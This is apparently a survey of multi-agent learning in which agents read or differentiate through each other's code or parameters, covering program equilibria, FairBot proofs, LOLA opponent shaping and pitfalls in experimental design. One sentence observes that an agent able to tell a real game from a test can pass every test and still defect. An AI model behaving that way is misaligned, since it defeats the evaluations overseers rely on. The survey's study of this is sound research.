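# Multi-agent learning in which agents read or differentiate through each other's parameters

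## The prisoner's dilemma between agents that can inspect each other

In multi-agent learning, several agents learn at the same time, and each agent's results depend on what the others do. Usually an agent sees only the others' actions, but some researchers also let it see another agent's parameters, program, or learning rule. This access matters most when all the agents would gain from cooperating but each one alone does better by not cooperating. Game theorists model that situation with the prisoner's dilemma, and most work on agents that inspect each other starts from it.

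### One round and many rounds

Two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the customary payoffs the game looks like this, the player's payoff coming first and the opponent's second. ("Opponent" just means the other player, whether or not their interests conflict.)

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
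| **Player defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the opponent does. Defecting yields 5 rather than 3 if the opponent cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the opponent defects. Defecting is therefore the best response to either choice, which means it dominates cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. The only Nash equilibrium here is for both players to defect, which gives them 1 each, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

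The exact numbers don't matter much as long as they meet two conditions (Grim, 1997). The four payoffs must keep this order, and steady cooperation must yield more than taking turns exploiting each other (3 against an average of 2.5 in the table).

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players meet repeatedly, so a strategy can react to earlier rounds. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Howard (1988) notes that a fixed number of rounds still leads to defection in every round. Both players defect in the last round because nothing follows it, so cooperating in the round before can't earn cooperation later, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Cooperation can last if the number of rounds is uncertain. A player who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gains 2 points in that round (5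 instead of 3) and loses 3 in the next (0 instead of 3). With these payoffs, cooperation between two tit-for-tat players is stable if the chance of another round is always at least two in three.

### What a naive learner does

A learning agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy. The numbers that determine the policy are the agent's parameters, or weights. A large neural network has billions of them, but an agent for the one-shot game needs only one, which sets its probability of cooperating. Training changes the parameters in small steps. The gradient of the payoff is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the payoff fastest, and a gradient step moves them a short way in that direction.

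When two agents learn at once, each one's payoff depends on both sets of parameters. A naive learner follows the gradient of its own payoff as if the other agent's parameters were fixed. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, defines the naive gradient this way and points out that it ignores the opponent's learning.

Let *p* be the agent's probability of cooperating and *q* the opponent's. The agent's expected payoff is 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*. Raising *p* changes this payoff at the rate −1 − *q*, which is negative for every *q*, so each naive step makes the agent less cooperative, and two naive learners end in mutual defection. The opponent's behaviour affects the agent's payoff far more than its own does, since raising *q* increases the payoff at a rate of at least 3, but the naive gradient has no term for any influence the agent might have on *q*.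 Hutter reports that ordinary gradient learners also end up defecting in the iterated game, where tit-for-tat is available but they fail to find it.

### Submitting a program instead of an action

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the text of the other as input and then chooses an action. The person or organisation that submits a program is its principal. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of programmers who submit software to a shared computer and use that software to decide whether to open their private disk space to public use. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes program games as a natural model for AI agents that transact with one another.

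A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the larger game in which each principal's move is to submit a program, so no principal gains by changing its own program alone. The definition requires every program to finish and produce an action, which Tennenholtz ensures by using a language without loops.

The dilemma has a cooperative program equilibrium in which both principals submit the same short program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee found this program in 1984 and Howard in 1988, and Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz found it again. When both principals submit it, the texts match and each principal gets 3. If one principal submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the principal who deviated gets at most 1. Neither principal gains by deviating, even though the game has only one round,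 no reputation and no outside enforcement.

Requiring the programs to be identical makes cooperation fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, observes that adding a comment to one program is enough to make both defect, as is writing one in C++ and the other in Python. Caspar Oesterheld, who researches program games, gives an even smaller difference in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. One principal writes "if equal, cooperate, else defect" and the other writes "if different, defect, else cooperate". Both principals meant the same thing, but their programs defect and they get 1 each. Principals can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but those who write their programs separately, perhaps years apart, mostly can't. Similarly, two neural networks trained from different random starting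 points will not have identical parameters.

Looser tests of the opponent's code can be exploited. Oesterheld recalls a tournament from around 2014 in which many entries checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words and defected anyway.

### Simulating the opponent, or proving what it will do

A principal cares about how the other program behaves, not how its code is written. The obvious way to find out is to run it. A program can run its opponent, with itself as the opponent's input, and copy the resulting action. This works well against a program that does not simulate. Against another program of the same kind it never finishes, because each program keeps running the other and no call ever returns an action.

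*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) ends the regress of mutual simulation by adding one line to the program. With a small probability ε, the program, called ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one copy draws the ε case and cooperates. The copy simulating it then cooperates too, and so on back up the chain to the actual move. The chain ends with probability 1, after about 1/ε calls on average, or roughly 100 when ε is 0.01.

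Oesterheld likens this to tit-for-tat played in simulation, with the blind cooperation standing in for the first round and copying for each later one. A deviating program that lowers its rate of cooperation by one percentage point gains 2 points in that one per cent of cases. The grounded program responds by lowering its own rate by 1 − ε of a percentage point, and the deviator loses 3 points in each of those cases. Deviation therefore brings no net gain as long as 3(1 − ε) is at least 2, so ε can be at most one third. This is the two-in-three condition from the iterated game, with 1 − ε replacing the chance of another round. For a milder dilemma in which the lone defector gets 4 instead of 5, Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives an upper limit of two thirds for ε.

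The method only needs to be able to run the opponent's code. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) count this as an advantage over methods that must understand the code, since a large neural network can be run even if no one can interpret it. They also show that the method fails in a three-player game when ε is small, because each simulation would have to start two more, each with probability 1 − ε, and the number of simulations grows without end. They fix this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, so that every simulated program stops at an earlier step than the program simulating it.

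Other programs search for a proof. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies one called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system for arithmetic, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as the formal system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this isn't obvious. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, and neither is programmed to cooperate first, so it looks as if both searches must fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them, like Critch himself, got it wrong at first.

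Two FairBots cooperate with each other because of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem says that if a formal system can prove "if this sentence is provable, then it is true", then it can prove the sentence itself. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". From the two programs' code, the system can prove that if A is provable then B holds, and that if B is provable then A holds. It can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" is provable, so both programs find the proofs they are searching for and cooperate.

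The version with no limit on proof length is not a real program, because no procedure can decide in general whether a proof exists. Critch showed that the result still holds when each program searches only for proofs up to a fixed length, provided that length is large enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since checked bounded results of this kind by computer, using the proof language Lean 4 (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

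The proof above never uses the fact that cooperation is the good outcome, so it still holds with cooperation and defection swapped. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also define the mirror image of FairBot, a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. It sounds friendlier than FairBot, but the swapped proof shows that two such programs both defect if they have enough room to search.

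FairBot and ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with more programs than the identical-program strategy does. Oesterheld's 2022 note proves that they cooperate with each other, although FairBot searches for proofs about its opponent and ε-grounded FairBot simulates it. The identical-program strategy cooperates with neither. Both FairBots also cooperate with a program that cooperates unconditionally, even though defecting would earn 5. Barasz and colleagues regard this as a serious flaw and offer PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. Oesterheld, in the interview with Filan, is less sure. One should not cooperate with a rock that happens to have "cooperate" written on it, but a program that someone submitted on purpose is different, because its principal may have picked it at random from a set that includes programs testing how one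 treats unconditional cooperators.

Cooper and colleagues stress a more practical limit of proof search, which is that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output. Filan and Oesterheld both read the proof-based results somewhat metaphorically, as a model of agents with good reasons for their beliefs about each other.

### How much a program equilibrium allows

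Mutual cooperation is only one of the outcomes that become stable when programs can read each other. Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem, which is a result about which payoffs can occur in equilibrium. A player's minimax payoff is the most it can get when the others try to minimize its payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1. Under the theorem, a set of payoffs can occur in a program equilibrium exactly when some combination of strategies produces it and every player gets at least its minimax payoff. The proof extends the identical-program trick by having every principal submit the same text, which contains the agreed strategy for each player and a punishment for each player whose program differs.

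The requirement that each player get "at least the minimax payoff" is very weak. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60 per cent of the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the steady cooperator averages 1.8 and the other 3.8. This is an equilibrium because a steady cooperator who submits any other program gets at most 1. The favoured player could reduce its cooperation to one time in three before the steady cooperator had nothing to lose by switching programs. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues prove that any equilibrium of the original game in which players do not randomise remains one when they submit programs that ignore their input. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) points out that, in other games, full transparency can also admit equilibria that leave some or all players much worse off than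 the Nash equilibria of the game without it.

Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Suppose two principals each write a program that cooperates only with an identical program. If one writes hers for the equal deal and the other writes his for the 60 per cent deal, the programs won't match and will punish each other.

### Access during training and access when acting

In all of these cases, a principal writes the rule and the agent runs it without learning. Agents that learn can have access to each other at two distinct points.

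During training, an agent can differentiate through its opponent's learning step. It computes how its own parameters will change the opponent's next gradient step and includes that effect in its own gradient. The best-known algorithm that does this is LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness). When it acts, an agent can take the opponent's policy as an input to its decision, as ε-grounded FairBot does. An agent may have either kind of access without the other.

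The one-parameter agents described earlier cooperate with a fixed probability *p* whoever they face. The opponent's payoff changes with its own probability of cooperating at the rate −1 − *p*. This rate is negative for every *p*, so an agent that sees the opponent's learning step perfectly still cannot turn that step towards cooperation. To do so, its policy must respond to the opponent's past moves or the opponent's policy. Being able to respond is not enough for naive learners, though. Hutter's agents could predict each other's play but still learned to defect under naive gradients.

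### Playing against a copy

Access when acting also raises an older question, whether a player should cooperate because its choice is linked to its opponent's, even if neither causes the other. The link is easiest to see when the opponent is an exact copy in the same situation, since the same procedure produces both choices and they cannot differ. This is logical dependence, a link between two choices that holds because one is computed from the other or because both come from the same procedure. Howard, in a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, sets out the argument for cooperating on this ground. Two good students given the same sum reach the same answer, so a player who cooperates can expect cooperation and a player who defects can expect defection. Douglas Hofstadter called such reasoning superrationality. The reply is that defecting dominates, because it gives a higher payoff whatever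 the copy does. Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, has the same structure. A player may take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Taking both boxes always yields a thousand dollars more than taking the closed one alone, yet the players who take one box are the ones who leave with a million. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory, which counts what the act is evidence for, recommends taking one. Barasz and colleagues call the dilemma with exchanged source code analogous to this problem, since a program that reads its opponent is in the predictor's position. The principal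 faces no puzzle, because submitting a different program causes the opponent's program to respond differently. The puzzle arises for the running program, which, as Critch notes, outputs its decision only after the opponent's reading of its code has already secured the benefit. For an agent that learns, training might settle the puzzle either way.

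## Choosing the game and what each agent may see

An experiment can show how training resolves this puzzle only if the resulting cooperation has no simpler explanation. Whether it has one depends on what each agent is allowed to see of the other, which game they play, and whom they train with.

### What an agent may see

An agent with the least access sees only the history of play. It can use that history to estimate how the opponent responds, and to reward or punish it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses agents of this kind. Each agent's policy is a sequence model, a network that takes in the whole record of an episode, and the agent isn't told whom it is facing. Using history doesn't reduce the opponent's privacy, but gathering it takes many rounds. History can be enough for opponent shaping, which is learning that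 takes into account how one's own behaviour changes what the other agent will learn. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes M-FOS, a method that shapes an opponent's learning without an explicit model of the opponent. A shaper needs a longer memory than a player of tit-for-tat. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) separates "history", what happened within an episode, from "context", what carries over between episodes as the opponent learns.

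A similarity signal is a number, given to each agent, that measures how different the two policies are. An agent can cooperate when the number is low and defect when it is high, so it needs very little input. However, something has to compute the number, and both agents need a reason to trust it. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* suggests using a mediator, or agents that can see that the same code base produced them both. An experimenter also has to explain how the number is computed, because the digits of a single real number could encode the opponent's entire policy.

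Hutter gives each agent a prediction of the opponent's action against it. In a game with two actions, a policy then consists of four probabilities: the probability of using the prediction, and the probabilities of cooperating when the agent ignores the prediction, when it sees predicted cooperation, and when it sees predicted defection. Like ε-grounded FairBot, every agent must sometimes ignore its prediction, in this case at least one time in a thousand. A formula then gives both agents' exact probabilities of cooperating. The setup is less realistic, though, because the predictions are perfect and the policies are very small.

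An agent with its opponent's source code can run it, search for proofs about it, or read it. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for the iterated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. The best model was right about 88 per cent of the time with the class names hidden, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled, so it was mostly following the logic. But the programs did not read the model, and none was written to fool it. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament of programs that received each other's source, in which the top three ignored it and played at random. In Glass's game, each player submits a strategy in plain English instead of code, and a language model interprets it. A strategy can then still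 be recognised when it is worded differently, but the interpreter sometimes misreads a cooperative one.

Full parameters contain everything about a policy, but in a form that is hard to use. If two networks read each other, the smaller one must take an input at least as large as itself, while most successful models are far larger than their inputs. A large reader can manage a small network. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, gave a language model the weights of networks that play repeated games, 1,218 weights each, and it recovered the full strategy in 62 of 66 replies. But a simple search that only queried the networks' behaviour recovered all eight strategies it was tested on with 256 queries, so at this size reading the weights mainly avoids test play. The model also repaired a deliberately damaged network in only 4 of 18 attempts.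 *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes such reading as "local arithmetic plus priors". *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) found that models could write a game strategy as code before they could write it as weights, so for now code looks like the more practical form of full access.

An agent needs access to its opponent's gradient only during training. The LOLA agents in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) need the opponent's parameters, the gradients of both payoffs, and the second derivatives that describe how changing one agent's parameters would change the other's gradient. For two networks with 1,218 weights each, the full table of these second derivatives has about 1.5 million entries, but software can compute the product LOLA needs without building the table. An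 agent that expects its opponent to use LOLA too needs third derivatives. An agent that can't see its opponent's parameters can estimate them only roughly from play, because shuffling a network's hidden units changes its parameters but not its behaviour.

### When access makes a difference

Seeing more of an opponent helps only if a change in its behaviour would change what one sees. Duclaux and colleagues prove a version of this for program equilibria without randomisation. If each player can always replace its program with one that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent, the outcomes of these equilibria are exactly those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an opponent on sample inputs has the same problem, because an opponent that can tell the real game from a test can pass every test and still defect.

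Duclaux and colleagues also varied the amount of access in a population of eight hand-written programs, where programs that earned more became more common. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. When programs required 80 per cent confidence that they faced an opponent they would cooperate with, every equilibrium was mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47, but every simulated population reached full cooperation at 0.48. When programs required only 50 per cent confidence, the threshold was 0.14 for signals about behaviour and 0.07 for signals about the text of the code. These figures come from one small library of programs that do not learn, but an experimenter who tries only one or two levels of access could easily miss such a jump.

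### Why repeated play confuses the result

Two agents that can read each other's weights may cooperate in a repeated dilemma for a reason unrelated to the weights, because tit-for-tat depends only on the opponent's last move. In the repeated game that Foerster and colleagues use, a policy is five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, which is enough to represent tit-for-tat. Access to the opponent's gradient may help the agents find reciprocity, but reciprocity can then sustain cooperation without that access.

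Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games have this problem at two levels. Their programs read each other's code, but they also play ten rounds per match, and the language models rewrite them over ten matches after seeing the opponent's previous version. A model can punish a defection within a match or in its next program. Fixing the number of rounds doesn't remove the confound, because the backward-induction argument for defecting only affects agents that learn to act on it. Weis and colleagues use exactly 100 rounds and consider this a good enough approximation of endless play because their networks are so small.

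In a one-shot dilemma there is no earlier move to reward or punish, so if agents cooperate when they can see each other and defect when they can't, with everything else the same, the access made the difference. Recent language models provide a clean baseline, since Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoopEval* that all the models they tested defected throughout in one-shot dilemmas. They treat repetition as a mechanism for cooperation in its own right, and found that it worked much less well when partners changed. The game's wording also needs care. Crayton cites Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, who found a circuit in a language model that suppresses equilibrium play when the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma and disengages when the labels are neutral.

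Even a one-shot game is repeated during training. Hutter distinguishes an inner loop, the rounds that agents play with their parameters frozen, from an outer loop, in which they update those parameters. His agents play one round between updates, so there is no inner loop, but they meet again after every update. Each may cooperate partly because of how it expects to affect the other's next update. Only tests after training can separate this incentive from the effect of the prediction.

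The payoffs also determine how strong the link between two agents must be for cooperation to benefit them. In Hutter's dilemma, each agent gets 30 if both cooperate and 10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 40 and the other gets 0. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 10 and raises the opponent's by 30, whatever the opponent does. An agent therefore gains from cooperating only if doing so raises the opponent's chance of cooperating by more than a third. In Glass's game, one player alone decides whether to split a sum of 60 equally or keep it all, and each further unit of money is worth less than the last. By sharing, the giver loses only about a fifth of the value that the receiver gains, so a weaker link is enough, and cooperation is weaker evidence that the agents read each other well.

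### Chicken and the Coin Game

In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve (cooperate) or go straight (defect). Hutter turns his prisoner's dilemma into chicken by changing only the payoff when both defect, from 10 each to −30 each.

| | Opponent swerves | Opponent goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Player swerves** | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| **Player goes straight** | 40, 0 | −30, −30 |

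Each player does best by going straight if the opponent swerves and swerving if the opponent goes straight, so the game has two equilibria in which one player swerves and the other doesn't. Each player prefers the one where the opponent swerves, but if both hold out for it, they crash. In a third equilibrium, each player swerves with probability 3/4 and receives an average payoff of 22.5. The equilibrium selection problem is which equilibrium the players reach, if any.

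Chicken shows a use of transparency that the prisoner's dilemma can hide. If an opponent can see that an agent will always go straight, its best reply is to swerve, so an agent can gain by being both readable and inflexible. The baseline is also different, because one naive learner learns to swerve and the other to go straight, for an average payoff of 20. Access to parameters has to improve on that average, and Hutter's agents sometimes did far worse. Small differences in starting parameters decide which naive learner swerves, so it takes many runs to show that one agent has an advantage over the other.

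The Coin Game spreads cooperation over many moves. A red agent and a blue agent move around a grid where red and blue coins appear at random, one at a time. An agent gets 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. If both agents go after every coin, each picks up half of them and gains an average of half a point per coin that appears. But a quarter of all coins are the agent's own colour and go to the opponent, so the agent also loses an average of half a point per coin and its average score is zero. If each agent collects only its own colour, both average half a point per coin.

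In the Coin Game, cooperating means steering past a coin within reach, and learning to do this takes a neural network and gradients estimated from sampled play. But the agents meet over many coins, so repetition is again a confound. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* also reports "pathologies" in the game that let simple strategies shape an opponent. Success in the Coin Game shows that a method works with larger networks, but it tells us much less about why the agents cooperate.

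### Whom the agents train with

"Self-play" can mean that one set of parameters plays both sides, or that two separate agents learn together. The choice can determine whether the agents learn to cooperate. Take the agent from the previous section that cooperates with probability *p* and has a payoff of 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*. If the same parameters control both players, *q* equals *p* and the payoff becomes 1 + 3*p* − *p*². Its derivative, 3 − 2*p*, is at least 1, so gradient steps lead to full cooperation even though the agents see nothing of each other. If the training code treats the copy's parameters as fixed, the agent is again a naive learner and comes to defect. A paper that reports cooperation in self-play needs to state whether its gradient treats the copy's parameters as fixed.

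Matches against copies can also affect tournament scores. Glass pairs every strategy with itself and with every other strategy. A strategy that shares with its copy earns about 6.9 from playing both roles, and one that takes earns 4.1. Glass calls this the minimal form of reasoning from correlated decisions. These self-matches reward a strategy for cooperating with its copy without showing that it can recognise any other strategy.

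Two separate agents that learn together avoid the shared gradient, but they may settle on a convention that works only between them. Pairing agents from separate training runs tests for this. If the partner is instead a naive learner, a shaping agent can push it towards cooperation and keep the larger share of the gains. A high rate of cooperation then partly measures how easy the naive learner is to exploit, so experimenters should report both agents' payoffs.

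Training with a mixed pool of partners makes it harder for an agent to rely on any one of them. In Weis and colleagues' experiments, agents spent half their episodes with another learner and half with fixed strategies drawn at random. They learned to cooperate when they had only the history of play, but defected when the researchers told them whom they were facing. The agents received the parameters of the fixed strategies but only a label for other learners. Because no learner read another learner's parameters, the result doesn't show that transparency destroys cooperation.

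The table sets out what a cooperative result, or in chicken an uneven one, could support under each design.

| Access | Game | Training partners | Conclusion it could support | Rival explanation left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | Repeated dilemma | Mixed pool | Agents can work out whom they face and adapt | The choice of fixed strategies in the pool favours cooperation |
| Opponent's gradient | Repeated dilemma or Coin Game | One other learner | Shaping helps agents find cooperation | Reciprocity sustains it without any access |
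| Opponent's gradient | Repeated dilemma | Naive learner | An agent can steer another's learning | The naive learner is being exploited |
| Predicted action and opponent's gradient | One-shot dilemma | One other learner | Cooperation doesn't need earlier rounds | Expected effects on the next update sustain it, or a private convention does |
| Predicted action and opponent's gradient | Chicken | Learners with different settings | One agent can steer the other to its preferred equilibrium | Starting parameters decided who won |
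| Similarity signal | One-shot dilemma | Copies first, then a separately trained agent | Agents can cooperate with others like themselves | Training with copies instilled cooperation that further learning would erode |
| Source code | Repeated dilemma | Language models that revise their programs | Models can write programs that cooperate | Reciprocity, or strategies recalled from training data |
| Full parameters | One-shot dilemma | Separately trained agents | Agents can recognise a cooperative policy from its weights | The reader relies on a feature of the weights that a defector could imitate |
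| None | One-shot dilemma | Copy with shared parameters | The training method favours cooperation with oneself | The gradient moves both players at once |

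## Differentiating through the other agent's learning step

Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA in 2017. It adds a gradient term for the agent's influence on its opponent, which a naive learner's gradient lacks. Most later work on opponent shaping either fixes problems with LOLA or tries to get the same effect with less access to the opponent.

### Deriving the update

Suppose the agent has one parameter, *x*, and gets the payoff *V*(*x*, *y*), while the opponent has one parameter, *y*, and gets *W*(*x*, *y*). (With more parameters, the products below become products of vectors and matrices, but the steps are the same.) A naive agent moves *x* in the direction ∂*V*/∂*x*. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent is about to take a naive step of its own:

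Δ*y* = η × ∂*W*/∂*y*

Here η is the look-ahead rate, the size of the learning step that the agent assumes the opponent will take. It may differ from the opponent's real learning rate. The agent then tries to raise the payoff it would get after that step, *V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*). If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent, gives a good approximation:

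*V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*) ≈ *V*(*x*, *y*) + Δ*y* × ∂*V*/∂*y*

The added piece is the length of the opponent's step multiplied by how much the agent gains per unit of that step. Changing *x* affects both factors, so differentiating with respect to *x* gives the naive gradient plus two new terms, which Hutter labels "anticipate" and "shape".

| Term | Formula | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | ∂*V*/∂*x* | Raises the agent's payoff against the opponent as it is now |
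| Anticipate | η × ∂*W*/∂*y* × ∂²*V*/∂*x*∂*y* | Adjusts the agent to where the opponent is heading |
| Shape | η × ∂*V*/∂*y* × ∂²*W*/∂*x*∂*y* | Turns the opponent's next step in a direction that benefits the agent |

The one-parameter agents from the one-shot prisoner's dilemma have a payoff of 1 + 4*q* − *p* − *pq*. At *p* = *q* = 0.5 and a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the naive term is −1.5. The anticipate term is +0.15, because the opponent is about to defect more and an agent gains less by defecting against a defector. The shape term is −0.35, because the opponent moves towards defection more slowly if the agent cooperates less. The total is −1.7, so the LOLA agent reduces its cooperation faster than a naive one. Shaping can't favour cooperation here because the agent's policy can't respond to the opponent.

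The 2017 rule leaves out the anticipate term because Foerster and colleagues wanted to isolate shaping, and they left the term's effect to future work. Later papers put the term back. Hutter also skips the Taylor expansion and differentiates *V*(*x*, *y* + Δ*y*) directly, a version known as exact LOLA. At least three rules are therefore called LOLA, and in some games they lead to different outcomes. The 2017 paper uses "exact" differently, to mean calculating the derivatives from a formula instead of estimating them from play.

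### Anticipating without shaping

The anticipate term is older than LOLA. Zhang and Lesser (2010), in *Multi-Agent Learning with Policy Prediction*, proposed that each player follow the gradient of its payoff against the opponent's predicted strategy instead of the opponent's current one. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, later named this rule LookAhead.

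Zhang and Lesser wanted to make learning converge, since naive learners may never settle; they were not trying to produce cooperation. Suppose one player gets −*xy* and the other gets *xy*. The only equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0, but the naive gradients point around it rather than towards it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by 1.01 each time both players take a naive step, so they spiral outwards. If both players also anticipate each other's step, with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the factor becomes 0.9901 and they spiral inwards.

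Zhang and Lesser proved that in two-player games with two actions each, anticipating players converge to a Nash equilibrium if the learning steps are vanishingly small and the look-ahead rate is small enough. The players also converge if only one anticipates and the other is naive. An anticipating player has to know the opponent's strategy and its gradient, but the paper also gives a practical variant that uses the player's own rewards to estimate what it needs.

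How small the look-ahead rate must be depends on the payoffs. In Hutter's game of chicken, the conditions require a rate below 1/40 for agents whose only parameter is their probability of swerving. Suppose the rate is 0.03 and both agents are going straight. Each would gain 30 by swerving (0 instead of −30), so each predicts that the other will raise its probability of swerving from 0 to 0.9. Against such an opponent, going straight has an expected payoff of 33 and swerving has one of 27. Both agents therefore keep going straight and crashing.

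In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, converging to a Nash equilibrium means mutual defection. The iterated game also has cooperative equilibria, but Letcher and colleagues found that LookAhead agents still mostly defect. Anticipating the other agent's learning step makes learning steadier, but cooperation has to come from the shaping term.

### The 2017 experiments

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma that Foerster and colleagues used, each agent received −1 per round if both cooperated and −2 if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and the other received −3. Each round counted 4 per cent less than the one before. Because a policy consisted of only five probabilities, the long-run payoff could be written as a formula, and the agents could use its exact derivatives.

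Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, which is almost complete defection, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06. By the paper's measure, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and naive agents 21 per cent. The payoffs are better evidence than these percentages, because if a fifth of the naive pairs had cooperated, as the 21 per cent might suggest, naive pairs would have averaged about −1.8.

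The paper also paired different kinds of learner. A second-order LOLA agent assumes its opponent uses ordinary LOLA. In each cell, the row agent's payoff comes first.

| | Against naive | Against LOLA | Against second-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | −1.99, −1.99 | −1.54, −1.28 | −1.46, −1.46 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28, −1.54 | −1.04, −1.04 | −1.14, −1.17 |

An agent does better with LOLA than with naive learning against any of these opponents. A naive learner also earns more against a LOLA agent than against another naive learner, though less than the LOLA agent earns. Against a LOLA agent, the second-order version gets −1.17, while ordinary LOLA would get −1.04, so these results show no incentive for agents to keep modelling each other more deeply. However, the comparison covers only rules that follow local gradients, and Foerster and colleagues expected that an adversary searching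 more widely might find ways to exploit LOLA. In a separate tournament against four older learning algorithms, LOLA had the highest average payoff in the iterated dilemma but ranked in the middle in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they don't.

In most games the long-run payoff has no usable formula, so the paper also gives a policy-gradient version, which estimates derivatives from sampled play. The mixed second derivative in the shape term is the hardest to estimate. The estimator multiplies the opponent's reward in each round by the derivative of the log-probability of the agent's moves so far with respect to the agent's parameters, and by the same derivative for the opponent. The average over enough games approaches the true value, but individual estimates are noisy. With this version, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 in the iterated dilemma and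 naive pairs still averaged −1.98.

This version still needs the opponent's parameters. To remove that requirement, Foerster and colleagues had each agent fit a model of its opponent by choosing the parameters that made the opponent's observed moves most likely, and refit it as the opponent changed. Each agent then used these estimates in the LOLA rule in place of the real parameters.

They tested both versions of LOLA in the Coin Game, using recurrent networks with 32 hidden units, which carry memory from step to step. Over ten training runs, naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60 per cent when they had to estimate the opponent's parameters. An agent that ignored colour would score 50 per cent, so estimation removed about two thirds of the gain.

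Those Coin Game numbers may be unreliable. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) reported bugs in the original code, including one that settled every tie in favour of the red agent, and concluded that the bugs make the original results irreproducible. In their corrected game, LOLA agents quickly learned to defect. They also used a different gradient estimator, larger networks and shorter games, so their test wasn't an exact replication. Still, their findings leave the small iterated dilemma, where the payoffs are exact, as the strongest evidence for the 2017 method.

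### A game in which shaping hurts both agents

Letcher and colleagues devised a simple game in which LOLA backfires. Two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways and push their pedals with forces *x* and *y*, where a negative number means pedalling backwards. The bicycle moves smoothly if the forces cancel, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. The payoffs are:

*V* = −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*x*  and  *W* = −(*x* + *y*)² + 2*y*

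With *s* = *x* + *y*, the payoffs add up to −2*s*² + 2*s*, which has a maximum of 0.5 at *s* = 0.5. Hutter's paper prints the total with a wrong constant, 1/8 instead of 1/2.

Each naive gradient is 2 − 2*s*, so naive learners stop at any split of the force with *s* = 1, where the total payoff is 0. At *x* = *y* = 0.5 both riders get 0, while at *x* = 2 and *y* = −1 one gets 3 and the other −3.

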